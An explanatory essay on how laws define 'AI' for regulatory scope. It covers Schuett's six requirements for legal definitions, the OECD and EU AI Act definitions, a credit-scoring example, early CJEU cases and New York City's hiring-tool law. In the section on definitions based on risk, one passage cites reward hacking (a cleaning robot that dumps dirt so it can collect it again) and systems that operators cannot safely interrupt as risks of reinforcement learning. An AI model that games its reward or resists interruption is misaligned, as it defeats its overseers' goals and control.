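# Defining "AI" for the scope of regulation

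## How to test a legal definition, and why Schuett says "AI" fails

A law about artificial intelligence (AI) needs a clause defining what the law applies to. Lawyers call this the scope of application and divide it into the material scope (what the law covers), the personal scope (whom), the territorial scope (where) and the temporal scope (when). The material scope is especially hard to define for AI because people use the term for very different things, including programs that play board games, models that write text, software that fakes videos and tools that diagnose eye disease. The risks of these systems have little in common. The term's meaning also changes over time. John McCarthy, who introduced it in 1955, complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more".

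In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, the legal scholar Jonas Schuett concludes that lawmakers should not use the term "AI" to define material scope. He first drafted the paper in 2019, reworked it after the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, and published it in *Law, Innovation and Technology* in 2023. He lists what the law requires of any definition, collects the existing definitions of AI, and checks whether they meet those requirements.

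### The term and its definition

A scope provision usually combines a clause of the form "this regulation applies to AI" with a legal definition of the form "AI means ...". The definition determines which systems the law covers. The term "AI" is a label, so lawmakers can change it without changing which systems the law covers.

The United States did this on 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, published on the White House's page *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Superintelligence ordinarily means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). But in the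 order it means whatever federal law already counts as artificial intelligence under section 9401(3) of title 15.

That paragraph, in the U.S. Code's chapter *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, covers any "machine-based system" that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" in pursuit of objectives set by humans. It adds that such systems perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use the models to work out options for information or action. A program that uses viewing records to learn which films to recommend fits this definition, but nobody would call it superintelligent. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety and President Trump's January 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025) both used the same paragraph to define "AI", so one definition has been used for two different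 terms.

The law firm Wiley Rein reads the order the same way in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Federal terminology changes, but federal law covers the same technologies as before unless Congress amends the statutes. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their old wording.

The definition may still change. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition of Super Intelligence. According to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026), Kratsios must also decide whether it should replace the one in the statute. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) puts the deadline at 28 November. No draft appears to have become public by 6 December, when Giella still gave the existing paragraph as the meaning of the term. But Kratsios owes the draft to the president,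 so he may have delivered it without its becoming public.

Two nearly identical labels can also have very different scopes. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed to ban "artificial superintelligence". Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the term as AI systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The film recommender falls far short of that definition, although it counts as "Super Intelligence" under Trump's order.

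Differences in labels do cause practical problems. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and Wiley Rein warns that federal wording may diverge from state laws, industry standards and companies' compliance programmes. A firm that deals with both California and the federal government will have to compare definitions, since the terms no longer match.

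Schuett argues that lawmakers may put "AI" in the scope clause only if they can also supply a good definition of it. Whether they can do so depends on what makes a legal definition good.

### Six requirements and where they come from

Higher-ranking law binds lawmakers in democratic countries, and a regulation that breaches it can be void. Schuett derived six requirements for legal definitions from European Union and United States law and from ordinary standards of good drafting. The last column gives his verdict on the existing definitions of AI.

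| Requirement | What it demands | Source | Do definitions of "AI" meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Leaves out cases that the law's purpose gives no reason to regulate | Principle of proportionality | No |
| Not under-inclusive | Takes in the cases that the law's purpose gives reason to regulate | Effectiveness | No |
| Precise | Makes it possible to tell clearly whether a given case falls under it | Legal certainty; US vagueness doctrine | No |
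| Understandable | Follows the natural use of language, so that non-experts can in principle apply it | Legal certainty; US vagueness doctrine | Debatable |
| Practicable | Lets people decide a case with little effort, from information they typically have | Good legislative practice | Debatable |
| Flexible | Accommodates technical progress | Good legislative practice | Yes |

Proportionality is most firmly established in Europe, where Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union bars the Union from going further than the aims of the treaties require. American courts apply proportionality in several areas of constitutional law, but not as a general principle. Effectiveness is the degree to which a regulation achieves its objectives. Schuett acknowledges that legal scholars dispute this concept, but he thinks the dispute makes no difference here.

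EU and US law have similar requirements for precision and understandability. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2009 that people must be able to know exactly what obligations a rule places on them. The US Supreme Court held in *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926) that a statute violates due process if people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". Practicability and flexibility have a weaker legal basis. A definition that lacks them wastes courts' time or forces the legislature to keep updating the law, but no court would strike it down for that.

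The first two requirements depend on the purpose of the particular law, so a definition can be over-inclusive only relative to that purpose. Congress wrote the definition in section 9401(3) for a chapter that sets up research institutes, an advisory committee and a national office to coordinate AI research. It makes sense for a statute of that sort to cover a game-playing program, but the same definition would be over-inclusive in a law that imposed safety duties. Schuett is considering laws meant to reduce risks, and his verdicts hold for those laws.

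Schuett draws his list from two jurisdictions and says it is probably incomplete. He expects it to be useful elsewhere, though, because the reasons behind it are rarely specific to one legal system.

### How existing definitions score

Schuett surveyed a dozen definitions by computer scientists, legal scholars and public bodies, many of which compare the machine with a person. In 1969, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky defined AI as the science of making machines do things that would take intelligence if people did them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the legal scholar Matthew Scherer and the British government's Office for AI gave similar definitions. McCarthy instead called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook describes AI as the study of agents that perceive an environment and act in it, and judges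 such agents by whether they act rationally.

The policy definitions draw on the academic ones. Congress put a five-part definition into the defence authorisation act for 2019, and its description of systems that think like humans or act rationally draws heavily on Russell and Norvig. The European Commission's 2021 draft covered software that developers build with certain listed techniques and that generates outputs for human-defined objectives. Schuett also included the 2019 definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The first sentence of section 9401(3), the American definition now in force, repeats the OECD definition almost word for word. His verdict therefore also applies to the American definition and, through it, to the federal meaning of "Super Intelligence".

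Schuett criticizes definitions of AI most strongly for being over-inclusive. Many systems achieve goals in the world but need no regulation, and his standard example is an agent that plays games. The OECD's definition is also too broad, because harmless systems also generate outputs that influence their environment. The American statute has an additional sentence, which Schuett did not quote, but it hardly narrows the definition. A chess program that learned from past games would still qualify, because it perceives a virtual environment, builds a model and uses it to choose a move.

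Some definitions also leave out systems that a regulator would want to cover. If a law defined AI as a system that achieves its goals, it would exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because of the same failure that makes the car dangerous. Schuett takes this example from Scherer. He adds the Turing test, in which a machine counts as intelligent if a person conversing with it cannot tell it from a human. That test would exclude every system that does not communicate in natural language, including many self-driving cars, whether or not they work well.

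The definitions fail on precision for several reasons. Those that refer to human intelligence depend on a concept whose meaning has long been disputed. Those that refer to goals replace one hard-to-define term with another. Schuett finds the rational-agent approach just as vague, though it looks more exact. In a complex environment an agent often cannot take the best action, so the standard has to be the action that is best in expectation, given what the agent could know. For example, a delivery robot might choose a longer street because it expects roadworks on the shorter one. To decide whether that choice was rational, a court would need the true probability of roadworks at that moment, which in many cases nobody can establish. Even then, because no system always chooses correctly, the court would have to decide how often a system must do so to count as rational.

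Schuett is undecided on whether the term "artificial intelligence" is understandable. Both words are common, which makes the term look easy, but few people could explain what "intelligence" means, and films and novels encourage them to imagine something human. "Super Intelligence" does worse by this standard, because its ordinary meaning is much further from the statutory definition than that of "artificial intelligence".

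Schuett also calls practicability "debatable". People can often tell from available information whether a system achieves its goals, but no court could run a Turing test each time a party disputed whether a product was AI.

Flexibility is the only requirement that existing definitions of AI clearly meet. Some are decades old and name no particular technology, which suggests to Schuett that they can accommodate technical change. McCarthy's complaint seems to count against this, but Schuett answers that it concerns what people casually call AI, while a written definition stays the same. The 2026 renaming supports him, since it left the statutory wording unchanged. But age is weaker evidence than he makes it, because Minsky's phrase has lasted in textbooks, where no one had to decide a case with it. The generality that lets these definitions outlive a technology also makes them over-inclusive.

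Schuett calls the scoring "necessarily subjective". He uses yes-or-no marks for convenience, and defends them because courts must ultimately give yes-or-no answers. A bigger problem is that he gives a dozen quite different texts a single shared mark on each requirement. A definition that demands success excludes the defective car, for example, but section 9401(3) includes it because that section covers decisions that influence real environments, whether good or bad. Two of the six verdicts also rely heavily on the Turing test, which none of the twelve definitions uses. The charge of under-inclusiveness is thus much weaker against the policy texts than against McCarthy. The charge of over-inclusiveness holds against nearly all the texts, and Schuett thinks redrafting cannot fix this, because a term this broad will always cover systems with very different risks.

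### Could courts repair the term?

Scherer objected that many laws use imprecise words and courts manage to apply them. Schuett replies that vagueness comes in degrees and that "AI" is near the extreme. He adds that a vague statute leaves the problem to judges, whose case-by-case rulings would together have to meet the same six requirements.

Schuett's first reply is an assertion. He does not compare "AI" with other open-ended terms that courts regularly apply, such as "reasonable care", so a reader who thinks "AI" is no worse than those has little reason to change their mind. His second reply is better, but it shows only that someone still has to decide what "AI" covers, not that judges would decide badly. The main problem with leaving the decision to judges is delay. Until courts have heard enough cases, developers must guess whether the law applies to them, which the principle of legal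 certainty is meant to prevent.

According to Schuett, Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley, as well as Jacob Turner, argue that judges are better placed than legislators to define AI. He does not contest this view, but treats it as a matter of legal tradition. Scholars from civil law countries, like himself, tend to favour definitions in statutes, while common law scholars are more used to definitions that courts develop. This concession makes his case against "AI" weaker where courts can develop the definition than where the legislature has to write it. Even there, judges can probably do more about vagueness than about breadth. A court can decide whether an unclear word covers a doubtful case, but if a definition plainly covers a harmless chess program, a judge who excludes the program is rewriting the statute.

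The European Commission's 2021 draft was a harder case for Schuett, because it used a single definition of AI and he broadly approved of the draft. He answered that the term was an "empty shell" and that two annexes determined the draft's scope, one listing techniques and the other high-risk uses. That answer is out of date, because the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024 no longer defines an AI system by a list of techniques. The OECD also revised its own definition in 2023. Schuett's survey covers neither text, so his verdicts do not automatically apply to them.

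## Deciding whether a system counts as AI under the OECD and EU definitions

The OECD's revised 2023 definition and Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act, the two texts missing from Schuett's survey, are nearly identical. Both define "AI system" rather than "AI". The OECD concedes in *What is AI*, its blog post on the revised text, that no clear line separates AI from other software. It chose to define "AI system" because policymakers can work with that term more easily.

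### How the wording came about

In November 2023 the OECD's member countries revised the 2019 definition that the American statute repeats, and the OECD published a reason for each change. They replaced "human-defined" objectives with "explicit or implicit" ones because nobody directly programs the objectives of a model like ChatGPT, which acquires them partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback. They added "content" to the list of outputs to make clear that the definition covers generative AI. They changed "real" environments to "physical" ones because virtual environments are real too, and added a mention of adaptiveness because some systems keep learning after release. Most importantly, they added that an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".

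The EU's original definition relied on an annex to the Commission's 2021 draft, which listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and a third group of statistical, search and optimisation methods. In March 2023 the European Parliament agreed on a definition that was effectively the OECD's, according to Biometric Update's *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition*. The final Act dropped the annex, but recital 12, a passage of the preamble that helps readers interpret Article 3(1), still names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. It does not mention statistical methods.

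In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was meant to simplify it. The Omnibus rewrites the definition of "safety component" in Article 3 and adds definitions for two sizes of company. It does not change Article 3(1), which still has its 2024 wording in the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

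### The seven elements

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) are the fullest official interpretation of Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act. The Commission first published them in February 2025 and issued the current text on 29 July. They are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) can interpret the Act authoritatively. They divide the definition into seven elements, and a system need not show all of them at every stage of its lifecycle.

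| Element | The Commission's reading | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Any hardware and software, including quantum computers and biological systems that compute | Almost nothing |
| Varying levels of autonomy | Some independence from human action | Fully manual tools |
| Possible adaptiveness | Learning after deployment, which is optional | Nothing |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | Goals that developers encode, or that one can deduce from the system's behaviour | Almost nothing |
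| Inference | Developers built the system with machine learning or with logic- and knowledge-based techniques | Most ordinary software |
| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Little, since other software produces them too |
| Influence on an environment | Effects on physical objects or on digital spaces and data flows | Little |

A system meets the autonomy requirement if it generates an output by itself, even from inputs that a person typed in. Even a spreadsheet formula seems to do that, so the decision nearly always depends on the inference requirement.

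Engineers usually use "inference" to mean a finished model turning an input into an output. In the OECD's example, a neural network receives the pixels of an image and returns the name of the object in it. But nearly every program turns inputs into outputs, so inference in this sense could not separate AI from other software. The OECD's explanatory memorandum (2024) therefore also applies the word to building the system, when developers derive a model from data or other input. The European Commission does the same. A spam filter qualifies because it learned its patterns from emails that people had labelled, and an early medical expert system qualifies because it draws conclusions about a patient's symptoms from knowledge that doctors supplied. Recital 12 excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

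### What the Commission leaves out

The European Commission names four groups of systems that may fall outside the definition even if some of them can infer "in a narrow manner":

- Aids to mathematical optimisation, which speed up or approximate established methods. One example is a machine-learning model that approximates the behaviour of clouds inside a weather simulation. The Commission mentions linear and logistic regression under this heading.
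- Basic data processing, such as a database query for last month's customers, an ordinary spreadsheet or a dashboard of sales figures.
- Classical heuristics, which use experience-based rules to find a good enough solution. The example is a chess program using minimax: it looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and picks the move that leaves it best off if the opponent replies well.
- Simple prediction, where a basic statistical rule would perform as well. Forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average is one case.

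The Commission's general reason for excluding these systems is that they have a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously. The adjustment criterion is hard to reconcile with the Commission's reading of adaptiveness. An image classifier that stops learning before its release is still an AI system, so a failure to adjust cannot be enough to exclude a chess program.

### A credit score with the same weights from different sources

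Suppose a lender estimates the risk that an applicant will default. It first computes

z = −3 + 0.04 × debt ratio (%) − 0.1 × years in job

and then turns z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). For an applicant with a debt ratio of 50% and five years in the same job, z is −3 + 2 − 0.5 = −1.5, and the risk is about 18%.

The program runs on a machine, produces a prediction without further human help, has an objective and influences whether somebody gets a loan. The remaining criterion is inference, so whether the program is an AI system depends on how the numbers −3, 0.04 and −0.1 were obtained.

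If a committee of loan officers chose the weights, the program looks like a set of rules defined solely by people, which would not count as AI. This is not certain, because the Commission counts expert systems as AI, and a lawyer could argue that the weights encode the officers' expert knowledge.

Now suppose the lender gave a program thousands of past loans, each marked as repaid or defaulted, and the program found the weights that matched them best. This is supervised learning, as in the spam filter, but the method is logistic regression, which the Commission mentions among its exclusions. Readers disagree about what the Commission meant. *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that systems based on logistic regression were excluded. The AI Law Decoded blog post *What Is an AI System, Actually* interprets the passage the same way and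 points out that banks and insurers rely heavily on the method, so many of their systems may fall outside the Act.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) disagrees, arguing in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that logistic regression stays in scope when people use it to make decisions about others. The Commission excludes optimisation aids because they only improve computational performance, whereas a model that assesses applicants is itself the decision-making model. ICCL also argues that the Commission contradicts recital 12, under which the capacity to infer takes a system beyond basic data processing. The Commission accepts that regression models can infer but still treats them as basic data processing.

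ICCL has the better reading. The Commission's detailed examples in this group are systems that help with calculations about weather or satellite bandwidth, and none of them scores people. Grammatically, the sentence may exclude only systems that speed up or approximate regression, not regression itself. But a lender who wants to stay outside the Act can point to the words "logistic regression" in an official document, and a regulator would have to explain why they don't exempt the lender's system.

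Small technical changes make the line even harder to defend. AI Law Decoded notes that the exclusion does not mention ridge regression, which fits the same kind of formula but penalises large weights. With a small penalty, the weights would hardly change and the lender would again get about 18%. The same formula is also a neural network with a single neuron. *How many neurons must a system compute before you can call it* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) argues that the basic computing operations on the two sides of the Commission's line are not inherently different.

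The applicant faces the same 18%, and perhaps the same refusal, in every version. Weights fitted to past loans can carry old discrimination into new decisions, but a committee can be prejudiced too, and the same weights treat applicants the same way whichever way they were chosen. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, so whether the lender has strict duties or none may depend on where the three weights came from.

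### Other cases that do not fit together

The chess exclusion conflicts with the European Commission's own list of AI techniques, which includes "search and optimisation methods". Minimax is a search method. The OECD discusses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an example of symbolic AI, and credits its good moves to its ability to reason about how a game might continue. Deep Blue used a form of minimax search with a hand-built evaluation of positions. The OECD and the Commission therefore seem to disagree about Deep Blue, although their definitions are almost the same. Schuett would welcome the exclusion of a harmless game player, but a chess program that learns by playing is still covered even though it is no more dangerous.

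The Commission gives early medical expert systems as a prominent example of AI, but later mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference. Its forecasting examples are also hard to reconcile. It excludes a machine-learning model that predicts network traffic and allocates a satellite's bandwidth, but includes one that predicts energy consumption from smart meters and weather forecasts, although both find patterns in data to forecast demand. The Commission excludes the satellite system because it optimises a technical process and performs about as well as established methods. Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"* criticises this kind of test for depending on a subjective view of the system's purpose and not on its technology.

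The oddest criterion is age, as the Commission treats long and settled use as a possible sign that a system does only basic data processing. Conventus Law calls this "hardly a principled basis" for a definition. The criterion also undermines Schuett's answer to McCarthy's complaint, because it would make the written test change along with casual speech. A scoring method could drop out of scope because lenders had used it for decades, which may show that the method is well understood but not that its decisions are fair.

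### Does the unclear boundary matter?

Conventus Law suggests that whether a system counts as AI may not matter in practice, because the EU AI Act imposes duties on few systems. The European Commission likewise says that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. It also warns against applying the definition mechanically and says that no exhaustive list of covered systems is possible.

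A broad definition does little harm to the maker of a spam filter if counting as an AI system brings no obligations. Systems that the definition wrongly leaves out are still a problem. The high-risk rules apply only to AI systems, so a credit-scoring system that falls outside the definition isn't covered, however much harm it does. The OECD warns that a simple system can still carry risk, although giving assurances about its safety may be easier.

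### The case for one general definition

The main argument for a general definition is that countries can share it. The OECD wants governments to use the same one so that their rules work together across borders. A company selling in several countries could then classify its product once. The OECD timed its revision partly to influence the EU and Japan. The effort to establish a shared definition has only partly worked. The American statute still follows the 2019 wording, which does not mention inferring how to generate outputs, and the disagreement over Deep Blue suggests that countries could adopt the same wording and still apply it to different systems.

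A general definition is also flexible. Article 3(1) names no technique, so lawmakers need not amend it whenever engineers invent one. It also gives officials a functional description to work from, which older policy documents often lacked. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) compares AI researchers' definitions with those in policy documents. It reports two surveys, run in May and July 2019, with 98 and 86 AI researchers in the final samples. Participants in the first survey rated whether six technologies, including licence plate readers, binoculars and the voice assistant Siri, were based on AI. Participants in the second chose between definitions of four types, which described AI as thinking or behaving, either like a human or according to an ideal standard. The paper then sorts the definitions in published policy documents into the same four types.

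Researchers preferred definitions based on what a system technically does, while policy documents tended to compare machines with people. Krafft and colleagues worried that such comparisons fit hypothetical future technology better than existing systems, and would lead regulators to neglect the existing ones. They had some evidence for this from earlier work on city technology, in which government employees had not classed licence plate readers or software for comparing booking photos as AI.

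The respondents were volunteers, mostly from mailing lists, though both surveys were repeated with 108 and 44 researchers recruited through social media and personal contacts. The study describes opinion in 2019, before the OECD's revision and before chatbots made human-like AI familiar. It supports defining AI by function rather than by comparison with humans, as the OECD and the EU both do, but it does not show that a functional definition can settle cases like the credit score.

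The OECD does not expect its definition alone to set the scope of a law. It says that "additional criteria may be needed" to narrow the definition for a specific context, and gives decisions about public benefits as an example of a use that may raise greater concern. Schuett could accept a definition that serves as a common vocabulary while other clauses determine what the law regulates.

### The EU text against the six requirements

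The verdicts below, which are not Schuett's own, come from applying his six requirements to Article 3(1), read together with recital 12 and the guidelines.

| Requirement | Met? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | Spam filters and chess programs that learn are AI systems, though they usually carry no duties |
| Not under-inclusive | No | A credit score with hand-picked weights is probably out, and a fitted one may be |
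| Precise | No | The answer is clear for large neural networks, but not for regression, search or expert systems |
| Understandable | No | A lay reader could not guess that "infers" refers to how developers built the system |
| Practicable | Partly | Developers know how they built a system, but applicants and courts often do not |
| Flexible | Yes | The article names no technique and covers language models |

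The verdict on under-inclusiveness is the most open to dispute. The Act's stated purpose includes a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and a refused applicant's rights do not depend on how the lender set the score's weights. But someone who thinks the Act should deal only with dangers peculiar to machine learning, such as patterns that no human has checked, would not object to leaving the committee's score outside the Act.

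### The first cases before the EU's highest court

The standards specialist Adam Leon Smith identifies two references to the CJEU from Bulgaria as the first cases to invoke the EU AI Act's substantive provisions (*First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, 2026). Neither reference includes a direct question about what Article 3(1) means.

Case C-806/24 arose when the telecoms company Yettel Bulgaria sued a customer over unpaid phone bills. The customer argued that the company's automatic fee calculation fell under Article 86 of the AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. The Sofia District Court referred the case to the CJEU on 25 November 2024, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision-making* (2025). Its 17 questions, set out in the CJEU's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL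 BULGARIA* (2025), mostly concern Article 86 and consumer law. The Sofia court uses the terms "artificial intelligence" and "automated decisions" almost interchangeably, but software that only multiplies usage by price would probably be basic data processing rather than AI, in which case Article 86 would not apply. The CJEU does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. The Sofia court also sent further questions in the same dispute, which the CJEU rejected on 18 December 2025 as manifestly inadmissible for lack of sufficient information (*Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026).

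C-245/25 concerns the definition more directly. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026) describes a dispute between two insurers in which an expert prepared evidence with software that simulates a road accident from data the expert enters. The first of the ten questions is whether a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence" can be a high-risk system. Since a high-risk system must first be an AI system, the CJEU could use the case to interpret Article 3(1).

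The CJEU could also avoid the issue. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* explains that the relevant entry in the list of high-risk uses covers systems used by judicial authorities or on their behalf, and that a court-appointed expert is not a judicial authority. It suggests a broader reading based on the *SCHUFA* judgment on data protection. In that case, a credit agency calculated a probability and a bank decided on the loan. The CJEU held that the calculation was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. That test would treat the committee's credit score and the fitted one alike. EU Law Radar still listed C-245/25 as pending in August 2026.

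## Defining scope by risk: techniques, applications and capabilities

The *SCHUFA* test depends on how a bank uses a score, whereas Schuett's alternative to the term "AI" starts with the risk. He argues that lawmakers should name the risk they want to reduce, find its cause, and define that cause in the law. He follows Jacob Turner's advice to ask why a law needs to define AI before asking what AI is.

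Schuett distinguishes three causes of risk: how developers make a system (its technical approach), what people use it for (its application) and what it can do (its capability). José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had already catalogued the characteristics of AI that matter for safety, but their catalogue leaves out harm from people misusing a system that works correctly, which a law would often have to cover.

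### A model definition for each kind of cause

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, is Schuett's main example of a risky technical approach. A cleaning robot rewarded only for collecting dirt might knock over a vase because doing so doesn't reduce its reward. It might also tip the dirt out and collect it again, which researchers call reward hacking. Operators may also be unable to interrupt such a system safely. A law aimed at these risks could define reinforcement learning as "learning a policy from reward signals that maximizes a value function". A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a value function estimates how much reward will follow.

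His first example of a risky application is facial recognition. Studies have found race and gender biases in it, which are especially worrying when the police use it, and it also threatens privacy. He borrows a European data protection body's definition of it as "the automatic processing of digital images which contain the faces of individuals" to identify, verify or categorise them. For self-driving cars, he points to an industry standard with six levels of automation, which American and European policymakers had already adopted.

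One of the capabilities Schuett lists is automated decision-making, the ability to make decisions "by technological means without human involvement". This excludes systems that only make suggestions to a person. Another is the ability to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Schuett compares a virtual assistant that reminds its owner of friends' birthdays with one that can buy things, whose owner may need consumer protection. EU data protection law already uses both concepts, so lawyers have some guidance on what they mean.

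### How the three kinds score

Schuett applies his six requirements to each kind of definition. The column for "AI" repeats his earlier verdicts.

| Requirement | "AI" | Technical approach | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
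| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |
| Requirements met | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Definitions based on techniques, applications or capabilities improve on the term "AI" mainly by being clearer and easier to use. A definition by technique still covers harmless systems, such as a game-playing agent that uses reinforcement learning. A definition by capability does too, since a vending machine and an industrial robot can both act on the physical world. Only definitions by application avoid being over-inclusive, because lawmakers often want to reduce the risks of one particular use, such as biased recommendations to judges.

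Schuett's own reasoning casts doubt on that pass. He fails applications on under-inclusiveness because systems with the same use can pose different risks, depending on how developers built them. But if some systems in a use are safer than others, a definition that covers the whole use is over-inclusive, not under-inclusive. A better reason to fail applications would be that the same danger can arise in a use the law does not name.

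Schuett's high marks for practicability are also generous. He says that information about a system's technique is easy to obtain, but someone refused a loan rarely has it. His mark for precision is generous too, because developers often combine techniques. They commonly train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning, so a law written for robots that pursue rewards too literally could also cover most chatbots.

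### What combining the elements gains and loses

Since no single kind of definition passes every test, Schuett recommends a multi-element definition, which requires two or more features at once. His example is a regulation for "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning". This would cover a police system only if it performs facial recognition and is based on supervised learning, which here would mean training on photographs labelled with names.

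Each added condition can only remove systems from the scope. It can therefore make a definition less over-inclusive but not less under-inclusive, and all three kinds of definition fail the requirement not to be under-inclusive. To illustrate the trade-off with invented figures, suppose that 40 systems need regulation.

| | Application test alone | Application and technique tests |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | 100 | 50 |
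| Covered, and in need of regulation | 38 | 30 |
| Covered needlessly | 62 | 20 |
| In need of regulation, but missed | 2 | 10 |

The technique test exempts 42 systems that don't need regulation and 8 that do. If the cases in each group are about equally serious, this trade-off is worthwhile only if missing one dangerous system does less harm than regulating about five harmless ones (42 ÷ 8 = 5.25). That may well be true for a rule about paperwork, but it is harder to believe for police facial recognition, where an error can lead to the arrest of the wrong person.

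Schuett's clause could miss systems in this way. In self-supervised learning, a model trains on unlabelled data by predicting hidden parts of it, such as a missing patch of a photograph. A police force could use such a model to compare faces, and its supplier could argue that nobody had trained it on labelled examples. The argument might fail, since the hidden patch serves as a kind of label and many developers add supervised training at the end. But whether the regulation applied would then depend on a dispute about training methods that has little to do with policing.

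The technique also matters for only some of the risks. Labelled photographs can carry bias into a system, so supervised learning is a plausible cause of discrimination. But a camera network that tracks people through a city invades their privacy however its developers trained it. A privacy law that covers only systems "based on supervised learning" would therefore exclude others that pose the same risk. Each element of a combined definition needs to be relevant to the risk that lawmakers want to address.

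Lawmakers can instead make individual duties depend on the technique a system uses. In the EU AI Act, for example, Article 10's rules on training data apply in full only to high-risk systems trained with data. This spares developers of expert systems with hand-written rules some needless work, but those systems remain within the Act's scope and must meet its other requirements.

### Was "AI" an empty shell in the EU's law?

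Schuett saw the European Commission's 2021 draft as already containing a multi-element definition, because it combined the techniques in Annex I with the high-risk uses in Annex III. He thought the remaining condition, that the system's outputs influence its environment, had no real effect on the scope. He suggested that the Commission say that the scope did not rest on the term "AI", partly to stop laypeople from thinking that the law regulated every use of Bayesian statistics. He also wanted it to distinguish between the techniques, because a recruiting tool based on simple statistics is less risky than one based on supervised learning. Finally, he wanted it to add capabilities to the definition.

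The term "AI" did little to narrow the draft's scope because the list of techniques was so broad. *AI or More?*, an Oxford Law Blogs post by Raimond Dufour and three other lawyers and legal scholars, complained that the list captured "about every technique currently known" and would label calculators as AI. If nearly all software counts as AI, the list of uses has to limit what is regulated.

The final Act still relies heavily on that list. Annex III now names uses in eight areas, including employment, policing and access to essential services such as credit. AI systems can also be high-risk as part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act imposes no duties for most other AI systems, which supports Schuett's argument.

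The list can also cover too much or too little. It can include a program that finds duplicate job applications, though Article 6(3) lets a provider show that such a narrow task poses no significant risk. The provider must document that assessment. A health app that gives risky advice may escape the strict rules if it does not legally count as a medical device. The Commission can amend the list without a new statute, so a list of uses may be more flexible than his word "debatable" suggests.

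But Schuett's description of an empty shell fits the draft better than the final law, under which software outside Article 3(1), probably including the committee's credit score, is not covered by the high-risk rules even in a listed use. The EU replaced the catalogue of techniques with a requirement that the system infer, which made the definition somewhat less over-inclusive and means that whether the rules apply depends on it in more cases.

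### New York City's law on hiring tools

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, has a much narrower scope than the EU AI Act. It covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races.

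DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the definition's three elements. The tool must derive from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence", employers must use it for employment decisions, and it must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets the last element only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached by other means.

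Suppose an employer gives a tool's score 30% of the weight, an interview 40% and references 30%. The law does not apply, provided the employer never uses the score to overrule the other two factors. If the employer swaps the weights of the score and the interview, the law covers the same software. Applicants and researchers can't see the weights.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues studied compliance with the law in its first months. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the students' finds and writing to the employers, the team counted 18 employers with a published audit and 13 with a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit.

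These numbers do not show what share of employers broke the law. An employer without an audit might use no such tool, might not know about the law, or might have decided that the law did not cover its tool. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether an employer broke the law or was outside its scope. Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

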